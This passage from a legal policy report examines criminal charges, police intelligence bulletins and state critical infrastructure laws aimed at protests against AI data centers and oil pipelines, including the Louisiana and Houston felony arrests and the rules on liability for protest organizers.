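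District Attorney Brooke Jenkins charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a guard at the house. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that the state charges carry 19 years to life. He pleaded not guilty on May 5, according to Newsday (2026). At a hearing in July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion (treatment in place of prosecution), though his lawyers were not then seeking it. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* reported the defense's view that the attack was "a property crime at best." The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, at which prosecutors must show enough evidence to justify a trial.

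Federal prosecutors brought two more charges, according to the complaint published by the US Department of Justice (2026). One is possession of an unregistered firearm under 26 U.S.C. 5861(d), which carries up to ten years. Federal law counts a firebomb as a firearm. The other is an attempt to destroy property with fire or explosives under 18 U.S.C. 844(i), which carries five to 20 years. The US attorney also called the attack domestic terrorism, which federal law defines but does not make a separate crime.

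The second federal charge may be open to challenge because Section 844(i) covers only property used in interstate commerce or in an activity affecting it. In *Jones v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who had thrown a Molotov cocktail into his cousin's house, because the statute does not cover a home that its owner uses only as a private residence. Prosecutors could answer that Altman does business from his house, or rely on what Moreno-Gama allegedly planned to do at OpenAI's offices. A working data center meets the commerce requirement, so anyone who firebombs one already faces at least five years in federal prison, whether or not the state has listed it as critical infrastructure.

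Jenkins's office had also prosecuted Wynd Kaufmyn of Stop AI, who opposed AI companies just as strongly. It charged her with misdemeanors for blocking a door and charged Moreno-Gama with attempted murder over a firebomb. The difference is consistent with charging people based on their conduct, and it is some evidence against the idea that San Francisco punishes people for criticizing AI. It is weaker evidence about cases in which officials must judge how threatening someone's words are.

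A third case has a looser connection to data centers. In June, police arrested five people over an alleged plot against a UFC mixed martial arts event on the White House lawn. According to the Miami Herald (2026), the authorities say the group planned to explode drones above the crowd and shoot people as they fled. Prosecutors charged the five with conspiracy to commit murder. The group's grievances included data centers, but the target had no evident connection with them. The case is therefore weak evidence that the data center disputes themselves are producing violence, though it does show that a violent group can adopt a popular cause.

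Threats are harder to count than attacks, but they have already changed how some towns govern themselves. After the Emporia arrest, city leaders received a wave of death threats. 404 Media's *City That Arrested Person for Clapping at Data Center Meeting* (2026) reported that the city then held its August 5 and August 19 meetings online with no public comment. The people who lost their chance to speak included residents who only wanted to ask about water. The city could have taken comments by video, so the threats do not fully explain its decision. Kansas already treats a threat of violence meant to frighten someone as a felony, and anyone who cares about open meetings has a reason to want the senders caught. Emporia planned to bring back in-person comment in September and to hold a vote in November on banning the largest data centers if a county court allowed it.

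None of these attacks or threats targeted the equipment inside a data center, which is the main thing critical infrastructure laws protect. The victims needed protection at home, so New Jersey's Daniel's Law is a more relevant precedent. The law, passed in 2020 after a gunman killed a federal judge's son at her house, lets judges, prosecutors and police officers keep their home addresses off public websites. Extending such a law to local officials would make them harder to find, but it would also make it harder for the press and neighbors to learn whether an official owns land beside a project.

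### The Philadelphia bulletin

Police had been watching the disputes for signs of violence before either April attack. The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, housed in the Philadelphia Police Department, is a fusion center, an office where local, state and federal agencies pool information about crime and terrorism. On December 4, 2025, it issued a 13-page bulletin that included about three pages on data centers. Sledge and Biddle obtained the bulletin and published it in June 2026.

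The analysts wrote that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers around Philadelphia, through physical or cyber attacks. They based this on news articles, a journal article and open-source reports from the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media* (2026). They had "medium confidence" in this assessment and acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans to target" any facility in the area. Their region had roughly 16 data centers, and developers had proposed three more.

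In the most contested passage, on what police should look out for, the analysts listed "indicators of an increased threat in the short term": "more disruptive First Amendment activity," small acts of vandalism, online calls to boycott or protest, and extensive criticism of higher utility bills. They claimed that more complaints and more protest would mean a greater danger of attack, not that everyone who complains about a bill is an extremist.

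They also described things that people had posted online. The table applies the true threat test to each, with the indicators at the end.

| What the analysts cited | Is it a true threat? |
|---|---|
| A user's wish to "burn down" data centers | No. Wishing for a fire is different from announcing that one will set it. |
| A blog post urging a "Butlerian Jihad Against AI," an idea from the *Dune* novels, that ended with "ATTACK!" three times | No. It named no victim, and a cartoon of a computer stuck with arrows accompanied it. It gave no target either, which also makes incitement hard to argue. |
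| A meme whose narrator feels "morally obligated to sabotage" data centers | No. Versions of it circulate widely with no particular building in mind. |
| Comments under the meme that discussed a proposed Amazon data center near Berwick, Pennsylvania, as a "potential target" | Probably not, since the building was only a proposal. The comments might still be early evidence of a plan. |
| Talk of visiting data centers with explosives | Possibly, if the user was describing a real intention and ignored the risk that workers would take it seriously. |
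| An image board thread on using magnets, explosives or an electromagnetic pulse | No. Teaching people to use explosives is a federal crime, however, if the teacher intends them for a violent federal crime. |
| Calls for boycotts and protests, and complaints about bills | No. The First Amendment protects all of these. |

One of the seven items might be a true threat, and the comments about Berwick also justified a closer look. Police do not need a true threat to read a public post, and a detective who ignored talk of carrying explosives to a data center would be negligent. Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, similarly defended the center's reports, saying that they provide "situational awareness" and do not characterize protected speech as criminal.

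Paul Hetznecker, a Philadelphia civil rights lawyer, objected that the analysts had treated legitimate local concerns as a breeding ground for something sinister. He thought their reporting of online talk about chemical and nuclear attacks showed how poor their sources were, and he hoped the bulletin would not chill debate about data centers. His worry has a precedent in Pennsylvania, where Governor Ed Rendell apologized in 2010 because the state's homeland security office had paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking.

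The list of indicators also fails as intelligence work. An indicator is useful if it appears more often before an attack than at other times. People complain about electricity bills in almost every place where a developer proposes a data center, and hardly any of those places have seen an attack. A Gallup poll found that seven in ten Americans oppose having a data center as a neighbor. An analyst can infer almost nothing from residents' anger about whether one of them will turn violent, and collecting more ordinary complaints makes it harder to find the few who might. Vandalism is rarer and much closer to sabotage, so it belonged on the list.

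In the Philadelphia analysts' defense, they wrote four months before the shooting in Indianapolis, and the danger they described in general terms proved real. By April, *‘No Data Centers’* (2026), on the website of the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, the state's fusion center, carried a news report of the Gibson attack. But the analysts expected attacks on data centers, while the attackers went to two homes, and counting boycott calls would not have led police to either.

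Federal rules offer a better standard. Intelligence databases that run on certain federal grants may not store information about a person's political views unless it relates directly to criminal activity and police reasonably suspect that person of involvement. The Philadelphia bulletin apparently named no individual users, so it may have fallen outside this rule. An agency could still apply the same principle to its list of indicators, keeping the comments about Berwick and the talk of explosives but dropping the utility bills.

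The bulletin was one of many. Wired's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* drew on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers. In one, a counterterrorism office warned that protests against AI could lead to civil unrest or attacks on data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*. Wired linked the monitoring to National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, which President Trump signed in September 2025. The memorandum lists anti-Americanism and anti-capitalism among the common threads of political violence, and the Philadelphia analysts took one of their examples from a self-described anti-capitalist blog. The memorandum may not have prompted the bulletin, since fusion centers had been reporting on pipeline protesters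 and Black Lives Matter for years.

People who believe that AI could kill everyone are a small part of this opposition, but a category such as "anti-tech extremism" could easily include them, especially since a few of their groups, such as Stop AI, openly break the law. Police had good reason to investigate the Stop AI co-founder whose alleged threats led to the OpenAI lockdown two weeks before the bulletin, but they would have had much less reason to watch everyone who shared his fears.

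### The claim of foreign money

Lawmakers have alleged in a letter that foreign money is funding the opposition to data centers. China is the country usually suspected. The idea isn't absurd, since China competes with the United States in AI and would gain from delays to American data centers, and foreign governments have stirred up American disputes before. In a column for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a critic of the industry blamed such theories on elites who refuse to believe that ordinary people have thought the matter through.

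To show that foreign funding drives the protests, investigators would have to trace money from abroad to a named group and show that the group used it to do something it would not have done anyway. Foreign accounts cheering on protesters online would show only that someone abroad likes the protests. Most of the opposition can be explained without foreign funding. Claremore's residents were angry because their officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, and a national majority dislikes the idea of living near a data center. The claim could still be true of a particular organization.

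If foreign interests were funding or directing opposition to data centers, existing law would apply. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the United States at the direction of a foreign government, or of certain other foreign interests, to register and disclose their funding, with some exceptions. Willful failure to do so can bring five years in prison. The FBI's rules allow it to look into such violations but forbid it to investigate Americans solely to monitor speech protected by the First Amendment. An inquiry would therefore have to start from evidence of payments or hidden direction, not from opposition to a data center. Residents who took no foreign money would keep all their rights, even if a group on the same side had a foreign sponsor. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive even foreign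 communist propaganda through the mail.

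## State pipeline protest laws and the arrests in Louisiana

Legislators passed most critical infrastructure laws after a fight over an oil pipeline, and the clearest evidence of how police and prosecutors use them comes from pipeline protests in Louisiana and Texas. These laws played no part in the data center arrests of 2026.

### From Standing Rock to nineteen states

In April 2016 the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, whose reservation straddles the border between North and South Dakota, began a campaign against the Dakota Access Pipeline, a 1,172-mile line that would carry oil from North Dakota to Illinois. The route passed under a Missouri River reservoir near the reservation, and the tribe feared a leak there. Thousands of people joined the protests. That December the Army Corps of Engineers refused to let the builder, Energy Transfer Partners, cross the river before a full environmental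 study. President Trump reversed that decision soon after taking office, and the pipeline opened in June 2017. The New Lede's opinion column *States challenge right to protest damage to water, land, environment* (2026) cites an estimate that delays from unrest and lawsuits had cost the company $8.2 billion.

The protests alarmed legislators in other oil states. In Oklahoma, an Indigenous-led coalition was preparing to fight another pipeline when Representative Scott Biggs introduced a bill to raise the penalties for trespass at energy facilities and many other sites. He told a House committee that concern about protests like Standing Rock was "the main reason behind this," according to *Critical Infrastructure Bills* (2019) by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), which tracks and opposes laws that restrict protest. The governor signed the bill in May 2017.

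The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings state legislators and corporate representatives together to write model laws, soon based one on Oklahoma's law. ALEC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Act* follows Oklahoma's wording closely and leaves blanks for each state's fines and jail terms.

Fifteen states had passed laws of this kind by April 2021, according to Inside Climate News' *Driven by Industry, More States Are Passing Tough Laws*. The New Lede gave a count of 18 in April 2026, while a news report that Portside republished gave 22. ICNL's *US Protest Law Tracker* listed enacted laws in 19 states as of October 2025, plus much narrower ones in Oregon and Utah. The totals probably differ because compilers disagree about whether to include narrower laws such as Oregon's, which punishes people who destroy or substantially damage infrastructure, or try to. Nineteen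 is a reasonable figure for states whose laws could apply to a nonviolent protester. These laws are part of a broader trend of restricting protest. By October 2026, ICNL had recorded 387 bills restricting protest of all kinds since 2017, of which 61 had become law.

Oil and gas companies promoted the infrastructure laws openly in several states. In Kansas, Senator Mike Thompson introduced the 2021 bill on behalf of a refiners' trade group, whose lobbyist told legislators that his client had written it. At a Louisiana hearing in 2018, the state's top oil and gas lobbyist sat beside the bill's sponsor and answered many of the questions. The Daily Climate's *Fossil fuel lobbyists helped push anti-protest laws nationwide* summarizes a Guardian investigation that found emails showing lobbyists had also influenced laws in Utah, West Virginia and Ohio.

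Trade groups draft many of the bills that American legislatures consider, so their involvement doesn't make these laws illegitimate. The laws also had support outside the oil industry. Some unions backed a similar bill in Illinois, and Democratic governors signed the laws in Louisiana, Kansas, Kentucky and North Carolina. Still, companies helped set the penalties for protesting against their own projects.

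### What the laws changed

Oklahoma's list of critical infrastructure ranges from oil refineries to telephone poles. Several states also included construction sites, which matters because people usually protest against a pipeline before it carries any oil. Wisconsin covered all the property of companies that operate oil, gas, water or chemical systems, which ICNL notes could include an oil company's headquarters. Under a similar law for AI companies, a protester like Wynd Kaufmyn, who received fourteen days in jail for the blockade at OpenAI, could face a felony trespass charge carrying up to six years.

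Oklahoma kept simple trespass a misdemeanor. According to Justia's *2025 Oklahoma Statutes* (2025), anyone who enters "property containing a critical infrastructure facility" without permission faces a fine of at least $1,000, six months in jail, or both. Trespass becomes a felony, punishable by a fine of at least $10,000, a year in prison, or both, if the trespasser intends to damage the facility or to "impede or inhibit" its operations. Prosecutors do not have to show that anything stopped working, so someone who climbs into a pumping station planning to block its control room commits the felony even if they never reach it.

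Whatever a trespasser is planning, Louisiana makes it a felony to stay at a listed site after an owner, lessee, custodian or "any other authorized person" has forbidden it, aloud or in writing. Ohio's law, signed in 2021, is milder. Trespass on marked or fenced infrastructure property carries up to six months in jail, compared with 30 days for ordinary trespass. It becomes a third-degree felony only if the trespasser intends to tamper with the facility, and "improperly tampering" is also a felony. ICNL lists a ten-year maximum for these felonies, but Ohio's sentencing law caps most third-degree felonies at three years.

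The increases were steepest in states that made entry or interference a felony even when a protester damages nothing. The table uses ICNL's figures, except for the old penalty in Arkansas, which comes from Grist.

| State and year | Conduct | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, 2018 | Staying at a pipeline site after an order to leave | Misdemeanor trespass | Felony, up to 5 years and $1,000 |
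| North Dakota, 2019 | Interfering with pipeline construction | Misdemeanor trespass, or no crime if the protest was lawful | Felony, up to 5 years and $10,000 |
| Arkansas, 2021 | Entering or staying at a pipeline site | Up to 1 year | Felony, up to 6 years and $10,000 |
| Florida, 2024 | Entering posted land that contains a pipeline | Usually up to 60 days | Felony, up to 5 years |

Some states also created crimes that don't require trespass. Mississippi's 2020 law punishes "impeding critical infrastructure," which includes "preventing legal access to" a facility or construction site. A protester can do that from a public road. If the blockade causes $1,000 in damage or economic loss, the crime is a felony with up to seven years in prison; below that amount, the maximum is six months in jail. The threshold is low, since an employer loses $1,000 when twenty workers paid $50 an hour are idle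 for an hour.

North Dakota's felony covers "interfering, inhibiting, impeding or preventing" the construction or repair of a facility. ICNL warns that police could apply it to a lawful rally that happened to delay trucks near an entrance. The statute requires a substantial interruption, which ought to exclude a short delay, but a protester can't know in advance what length of delay a prosecutor would consider substantial.

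Legislators in other states narrowed their bills after hearing objections. Kentucky removed the words "impede" and "inhibit" and made it a felony to tamper with a facility in a way that makes its operations harmful or dangerous. Utah's law covers substantially impeding a facility only if doing so causes widespread injury or damage. Both laws still allow severe punishment for sabotage, but a peaceful sit-in would bring a lesser charge. Mississippi and North Dakota therefore chose their broader wording, and a state that wants to protect its data centers faces the same choice between broad and narrow language.

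### The argument from sabotage

Supporters of the laws could cite actual incidents. In October 2016, five activists closed emergency valves on oil pipelines in four states. They phoned the companies first, but the industry argued that an unplanned shutdown could cause a rupture. An accidental gas pipeline explosion in San Bruno, California, had killed eight people in 2010. In Iowa, two women burned construction equipment along the Dakota Access Pipeline and pierced its valves with cutting torches. A judge ordered one of them, Jessica Reznicek, to pay about $3.2 million in restitution.

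Scott Lauermann of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade group, told Inside Climate News that such acts showed the need for "additional measures" to protect facilities while preserving peaceful protest. Senator Thompson said he wanted to deter serious damage and did not intend the Kansas law to target peaceful protesters, even those who block work on a pipeline. But his bill made it a felony to trespass with intent to "impede" a facility, so peaceful protesters who trespassed to block work would have to rely on prosecutors not to charge them.

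North Carolina, by contrast, passed its law in response to an attack in December 2022, when someone shot at two electrical substations in Moore County and cut off power to about 45,000 customers. The 2023 law made it a felony to obstruct or impair an energy facility, with a possible sentence of more than 15 years. Such an attack endangers people who depend on electricity for heat or medical equipment, and the case for a severe penalty is strong. However, the same wording covers people who block workers from reaching a pipeline construction site.

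Opponents mainly argued that these acts were already crimes. Minnesota's governor, Mark Dayton, vetoed a bill in May 2018 because, ICNL reports, he thought the state's trespass and property damage laws already covered the conduct, and did so more clearly. Trespass on infrastructure property was already a gross misdemeanor in Minnesota, with up to a year in jail. The bill would mainly have extended liability to people who recruited, trained or advised trespassers. Two months earlier, Wyoming's governor, Matt Mead, had vetoed a bill that would have imposed up to ten years for trespass with intent to impede a facility. In 2020 Governor John Bel Edwards of Louisiana, who had signed his state's pipeline amendment, vetoed a bill that would have set a sentence of three to 15 years for entering critical infrastructure during a state of emergency.

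The Reznicek case supports Dayton's argument. Federal prosecutors charged her under an existing law against damaging energy facilities, and a judge sentenced her to eight years in prison. A Minnesota case counts against it. In October 2018 a judge acquitted two of the activists who had closed valves there, because the prosecution had not proved that they damaged the pipeline. People can shut down a facility without breaking any part of it, and a law that punishes only damage does not cover them. States can fix that gap by making it a serious crime to operate a pipeline's valves or a power station's switches without permission, and they don't need to make it a felony to stand on the land above a pipe.

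### Seventeen arrests in Louisiana

Louisiana had a critical infrastructure law long before Standing Rock. The 2004 version made it a crime to enter a refinery, power station or similar site without permission if a physical barrier completely enclosed the site. In 2015 legislators extended the law to people who refuse to leave. The maximum sentence was then six years, according to Justia's *2015 Louisiana Laws* (2015), so trespassing at a refinery was already a felony.

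The 2018 amendment, which the Louisiana Mid-Continent Oil and Gas Association drafted, added pipelines and the construction sites of all listed facilities. Louisiana has about 125,000 miles of pipelines, mostly underground. By then the maximum sentence was five years. Legislators removed a proposed conspiracy offense and exempted lawful assembly and "peaceful and orderly" demonstrations. They also exempted recreation and commercial activity around pipelines, including fishing, hunting, boating and birdwatching. The amendment took effect on August 1, 2018.

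Energy Transfer was then building the Bayou Bridge Pipeline, a 162-mile line from Texas to refineries in Louisiana. Its route crossed the Atchafalaya Basin, a huge swamp where people fish for crawfish. On August 9, officers pulled three protesters out of a canoe and a kayak near a construction site and arrested them under the amended law. The officers were off duty and working for a private security contractor hired by Energy Transfer. ICNL notes that crawfishermen were out in similar waters near pipelines at the time. A claim of selective prosecution needs that sort of comparison, but it would also matter whether anyone had ordered the crawfishermen to leave.

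Two later protests were more disruptive. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *White Hat v. Landry* (2024) gives the deputies' account of them. On August 18, Ramon Mejía, a protester, and Karen Savage, an independent journalist, were underneath a "sky pod" that hung in a tree from a rope attached to the pipeline. The crew had to stop work to avoid hurting anyone. On September 3, 30 to 35 people gathered at the site. Some allegedly climbed on construction machines, threw mud into an excavator's exhaust and fuel tank, and locked a guard shack and took the key. The group left on condition that the workers leave too, and came back when the machines restarted.

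Police arrested Savage a second time over the September protest, along with Anne White Hat, a Lakota activist. Deputies handcuffed Savage at a boat ramp far from the construction site, according to Savage's *I Was Targeted Under Louisiana’s Felony Trespassing Law for Reporting on Police*.

The felony accusation depended on the protesters' having stayed after someone with authority told them to leave, not on the mud put in an excavator's fuel tank, which would ordinarily be charged as vandalism. It was unclear who had that authority. More than 400 people owned shares in the 38-acre tract, and about 350 had made agreements with the pipeline company. Several of the others had invited the protesters and wanted the construction workers removed, while another co-owner had told deputies to keep the protesters out. The company had started building before it acquired the remaining shares, and a state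 appeals court later ruled that the company had trespassed.

Police arrested Savage and 16 protesters under the amended law. The protesters' lawyers say their clients faced felony charges, but the district attorney, Bofill Duhé, never filed formal charges in court. He had four years to decide and took nearly three. In July 2021 Duhé wrote to "affirmatively disavow any future prosecution" of all 17, as McConnaughey reported in *Lawyers* (2021).

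By then White Hat, Mejía and Savage were suing Duhé, and a federal judge had recently allowed their case to proceed. Their lawyer, Pamela Spees, thought he had made the promise to try to end the lawsuit. The Center for Constitutional Rights, which represented them, quoted Spees in its announcement, *Bayou Bridge Pipeline Protesters, Journalist Celebrate Victory for Free Speech*, as saying the decision confirmed that something was "seriously wrong with this law." Duhé had not said that, and he later declined to take a position on whether the law was constitutional. The disputed ownership of the land would also have made a conviction difficult.

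### The White Hat lawsuit

The three had sued in May 2019, together with some of the landowners and several community groups. They argued that the law was vague and overbroad, and that legislators had aimed it at pipeline opponents because of their views.

The plaintiffs argued that the statute was vague because it does not define a pipeline's "premises," which might mean the ground directly above the pipe, the company's right-of-way, or the whole tract. They warned that, because people can't see a buried pipeline, someone in a public park could become a felon by refusing to leave a spot above an unmarked gas line. They argued that the old law had avoided this problem because visitors could see where a refinery began.

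The courts narrowed the case before reaching that argument. One judge dismissed the claims against the state's attorney general in 2020, and another dismissed the landowners and community groups in 2021. In 2024 Judge Robert Summerhays ruled for the state without a trial. He called the law "essentially a trespass statute" that gives one type of property extra protection. To answer the concern about parks, he adopted a limiting construction, a narrow reading that keeps a law constitutional. He read "premises" to cover only property from which the owner or custodian can legally exclude people, which leaves out public parks and sidewalks.

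The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by two votes to one in *White Hat v. Murrill* (2025). Judge James Graves wrote that, on the narrow reading, police need to establish that a pipeline or pipeline construction site is on private property or on public property closed to the public, that someone with legal authority asked the person to leave, and that the person refused. Property records can show who has that authority, and construction crews usually mark their work areas with flags or signs. He added that a law isn't vague just because some cases under it will be close.

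The majority also rejected the claim of viewpoint discrimination. The plaintiffs had shown that an industry association proposed the amendment and that legislators had protesters in mind. Graves quoted *Hill v. Colorado* (2000), where the Supreme Court upheld a limit on how closely people could approach others outside health clinics. Under *Hill*, a law does not discriminate by viewpoint merely because its sponsors were reacting to the conduct of one side in a debate. The state had legitimate reasons to limit trespass, including the safety of the trespassers, and Graves noted that an intruder could cause widespread power outages by flipping a switch, without damaging anything. The decision makes it much harder to win a case against a critical infrastructure law by proving who wrote it and why.

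Judge Stephen Higginson dissented only on vagueness. He thought the majority had invented the exception for public places, since police officers are plainly custodians of public buildings and can order people out of them. He was more troubled that, on the plain text, a woman could become a felon for protesting on her own property if a co-owner told her to stop. The arrests in St. Martin Parish came close to that, he wrote, because deputies had acted "on the word of the actual trespasser." He contrasted Louisiana's law with Oklahoma's, which requires willful trespass and covers places enclosed by a fence or other barrier.

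Higginson's argument about the narrow reading was stronger than the majority's. The majority relied on the attorney general's assurance that the law does not apply in places open to the public. But it had held earlier in the same opinion that the plaintiffs could not sue her because district attorneys control nearly all prosecutions in Louisiana. Her assurance therefore came from an official who does not usually decide whether to charge people. A federal court's reading of a state law also does not bind Louisiana's courts. A person arrested in a park would have a strong defense, but could raise it only after the arrest.

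The ruling still stood in June 2026, when the Climate Litigation Database showed no later decision in *White Hat v. Murrill*. It would help any state defend a law that lists data centers. Higginson's objections depend on buried pipes and divided ownership, whereas a data center is a large building, usually behind a fence, and its operator can easily show who controls the land. A trespasser there would have trouble claiming not to know where the facility began. A law that also punished people for impeding access would raise harder questions, because it could apply to people outside the fence.

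Louisiana may not need a new law to protect data centers. The Louisiana Legislature's 2024 amendment, *HB No. 507*, lists "data network facilities" as critical infrastructure. That phrase could well cover data centers, in which case the provision on construction sites would apply to the large campus Meta has been building in northeast Louisiana.

The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 429* (2026) further extended the law to cover oil fields, drinking water systems and sewage plants, and made unauthorized entry to an oil field one of the crimes that can count as terrorism. Terrorism in Louisiana also requires an intent to intimidate or coerce the public, or to influence the government by intimidation or coercion, so entry alone would not be enough. But most protesters want to influence the government, and a prosecutor who regarded a blockade as coercion could try to charge them with terrorism.

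### The Houston bridge

Texas's law, which took effect on September 1, 2019, made it a felony to enter or remain on a critical infrastructure facility and "impair or interrupt" its operation, with up to two years in jail and a $10,000 fine. Eleven days later, Greenpeace activists hung on ropes from the Fred Hartman Bridge near Houston, above the ship channel, the country's busiest route for oil tankers. They hoped to stay for 24 hours, through a Democratic presidential debate in the city that night. The Maritime Executive's *Greenpeace Settles State Charges for Houston Ship Channel Protest* (2021) describes how sheriff's deputies went over the side and arrested them in midair. The protest closed the channel for 18 hours.

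Harris County prosecutors brought felony charges against 31 people. These were the first felony charges in the country under the new generation of laws, according to Inside Climate News' *Greenpeace Activists Avoid Felony Charges Following a Protest Near Houston’s Oil Port*. In March 2020 a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether there is enough evidence for a felony trial, refused to approve any felony charges, Hampton reported in *Jury Opposes Felony Charges for Protesters Who Shut Houston Ship Channel* (2020). The grand jury approved 25 misdemeanor charges for obstructing a highway or other passageway, and the other six cases ended before it considered them.

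The 25 defendants settled in November 2021. Each agreed to pay $250 in court costs, and the state agreed to dismiss the charges if they committed no further violations for six months. Greenpeace paid $58,450 to local emergency services, according to JURIST's *Climate protestors agree to settlement after Texas prosecutor drops charges* (2021). Federal prosecutors had separately charged 22 of the activists with obstructing navigable waters. In May 2022, those 22 activists also reached an agreement that would clear them, according to Common Dreams' *Climate Activists Who Blocked Houston Bridge to Fossil Fuel Traffic Cleared* (2022).

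Grand juries meet in secret, so the public doesn't know why this one refused. Greenpeace's lawyers had argued that the activists hadn't violated the new law, and some jurors may have doubted that people hanging from a highway bridge had entered an oil facility. Others may have thought a felony too harsh for people who had damaged nothing. The protest had stopped tanker traffic for most of a day, as the law's supporters had feared. The authorities still recovered the cost of the emergency response using only ordinary misdemeanor charges.

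### Forty-eight felony cases and no felony convictions

In Louisiana and Texas together, 48 people were arrested or charged under the new felony provisions. None went to trial on a felony, and none has been convicted under either law over these protests.

| Place | People accused of a felony | Formal felony charges that went forward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Martin Parish, Louisiana, 2018 | 17 | 0 | The district attorney promised not to prosecute |
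| Houston, Texas, 2019 | 31 | 0 | 25 misdemeanor cases settled, with dismissal after six months; 6 cases ended earlier |

Arrests outside Louisiana seem to have been rare, although the figure of 48 is not a national total. The New Lede reported in 2026, citing people who track the state laws, that the laws had led to few arrests. Ashley Nicole McCray, who led the pipeline opposition in Oklahoma, told Inside Climate News that she and others had been ready to get arrested so they could challenge the state's law in court. The one time they tried, by blocking construction equipment, the police left them alone.

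Minnesota prosecutors also lost cases under the kind of existing law that Dayton had considered sufficient. During protests against Line 3, an oil pipeline from Canada, Shanai Matteson spoke to fellow opponents but never went to the construction site. Prosecutors watched a video of her remarks and, five months later, charged her with aiding and abetting trespass on critical infrastructure. MPR News' *Oil and water* (2022) reported that Judge Leslie Metzen acquitted her in July 2022 for lack of evidence, before the defense had presented its case.

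The next year Metzen dismissed all charges, including gross misdemeanor trespass, against three Native women whom authorities had identified from social media posts after a protest (MPR News, *Judge dismisses pipeline protest charges against 3 Native women*, 2023). Dayton's veto had stopped a bill that would have expanded liability for people who advise trespassers, but it could not stop a prosecutor from stretching ordinary aiding and abetting rules to cover a speech.

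There may be few convictions because the laws are badly drafted, or because prosecutors and jurors think the penalties are out of proportion to what protesters do. The laws may also have deterred people from breaking them. McCray said she had given up civil disobedience against oil and gas projects, partly because of Oklahoma's law, though how far such laws deter lawful protest is a separate question. Court records don't show which explanation is right, because they don't include people who stayed home.

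The arrests harmed people even without convictions. Savage spent nearly three years waiting to learn whether she would face a felony trial for something that had happened while she was reporting. ICNL points out that people can lose a job, a home or custody of a child after a felony arrest, even if they are never charged. An arrest that police do not expect to lead to a conviction can still keep an opponent away from a construction site during the weeks that matter. The company finished its Louisiana pipeline in 2019, two years before Duhé wrote his letter.

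The cases are stronger evidence against the claim that states needed such broad laws to stop sabotage. Those in Louisiana involved boats, a tree platform and a muddied excavator, and the one in Houston involved people on ropes. Reznicek, who did pierce a pipeline, went to prison under a federal law that Congress had passed more than thirty years earlier.

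## Holding groups and donors liable for protest

The 48 people accused of felonies in Louisiana and Texas had all gone to a protest site. Other laws and lawsuits target supporters who weren't there, such as the group that trained the protesters or the donor who paid for the bus. This liability threatens an advocacy group more than a member's fine does. Wynd Kaufmyn could work off her fines with community service, but a large judgment can close an entire organization, including the parts that only publish research or lobby. Nosek's *The Fossil Fuel Industry's Push to Target Climate Protesters in the U.S.* argues that harsher penalties for protesters and lawsuits against their supporters deter more together than separately.

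There is a fair argument for holding organizations liable. If the law can punish only the people who block a road, a group can plan a blockade, recruit volunteers to be arrested and keep its money. But it is difficult to hold that group liable without also holding liable everyone who helped with a lawful protest.

### The rule in Claiborne Hardware

The main constitutional limit comes from *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), a case about a boycott of merchants in Mississippi. A few people had enforced the boycott with violence. The state courts held 92 people and organizations jointly liable for about $1.25 million, based on all the merchants' losses over seven years. The Supreme Court reversed because the peaceful boycott was protected, so the merchants could recover only losses caused by unlawful conduct.

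The Court also limited who could be held liable. A member of a group is liable for other members' violence only if the group itself had unlawful aims and the member specifically intended to further them. A leader is liable for unlawful acts he authorized, directed or ratified (approved afterward as his own). An organization is liable for what its agents do within the authority it gave them, and for other acts it knew about and specifically ratified. The NAACP had neither authorized nor ratified the unlawful acts.

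### Fines for "conspirator" organizations

Oklahoma's 2017 critical infrastructure law, a response to Standing Rock, fines a group ten times as much as an individual if a court finds that the group was a "conspirator" with someone who broke the law. The group's fine is at least $10,000 for simple trespass, at least $100,000 for trespass with intent to impede a facility, and $1 million for damaging one. A companion law lets property owners seek damages from anyone who pays a trespasser.

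Conspiracy ordinarily requires an agreement to commit the crime. If courts read the clause to require one, it is compatible with *Claiborne*, because a group that agreed to a crime did more than associate with the criminal. But prosecutors usually prove agreements indirectly, through meetings, messages and shared plans, and coalitions have many of these. Inside Climate News reported that leaders of groups like the Sierra Club feared they could face trials and steep fines because a coalition partner practiced civil disobedience.

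### South Dakota's riot boosting law

South Dakota went further in March 2019, as it prepared for protests against the Keystone XL oil pipeline. Governor Kristi Noem signed a law that let the state and local governments sue for "riot boosting." The law covered anyone who "directs, advises, encourages, or solicits" people taking part in a riot to use force or violence, even if that person was not at the riot. As few as three people using or threatening force together counted as a riot. Someone who paid or solicited another person to break the law or "to be arrested" could owe triple damages.

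Noem's concern about cost was reasonable. Policing the Standing Rock protests had been expensive for North Dakota, and a federal judge later ordered the US government to pay the state $27.8 million for failing to control the protests. But existing law already let South Dakota prosecute rioters and the people who incited them.

Dakota Rural Action, a local farm and conservation group, sued with the Sierra Club, Indigenous organizations and activists. In September 2019, in *Dakota Rural Action v. Noem*, Judge Lawrence Piersol blocked the law's main speech provisions and similar wording in older criminal statutes. Words such as "advises" and "encourages" cover far more than incitement to imminent lawlessness. Piersol asked whether a letter to the editor supporting a protest would be covered. He also noted that a law like this could have made Martin Luther King Jr. liable for the 1963 protests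 in Birmingham, Alabama.

The state settled in October 2019 and, as Nosek notes, agreed not to enforce the provisions the court had found problematic. The next year, legislators passed a replacement that keeps a remedy against people who organize riots but exempts advocacy unless it urges imminent force or violence.

### Energy Transfer v. Greenpeace

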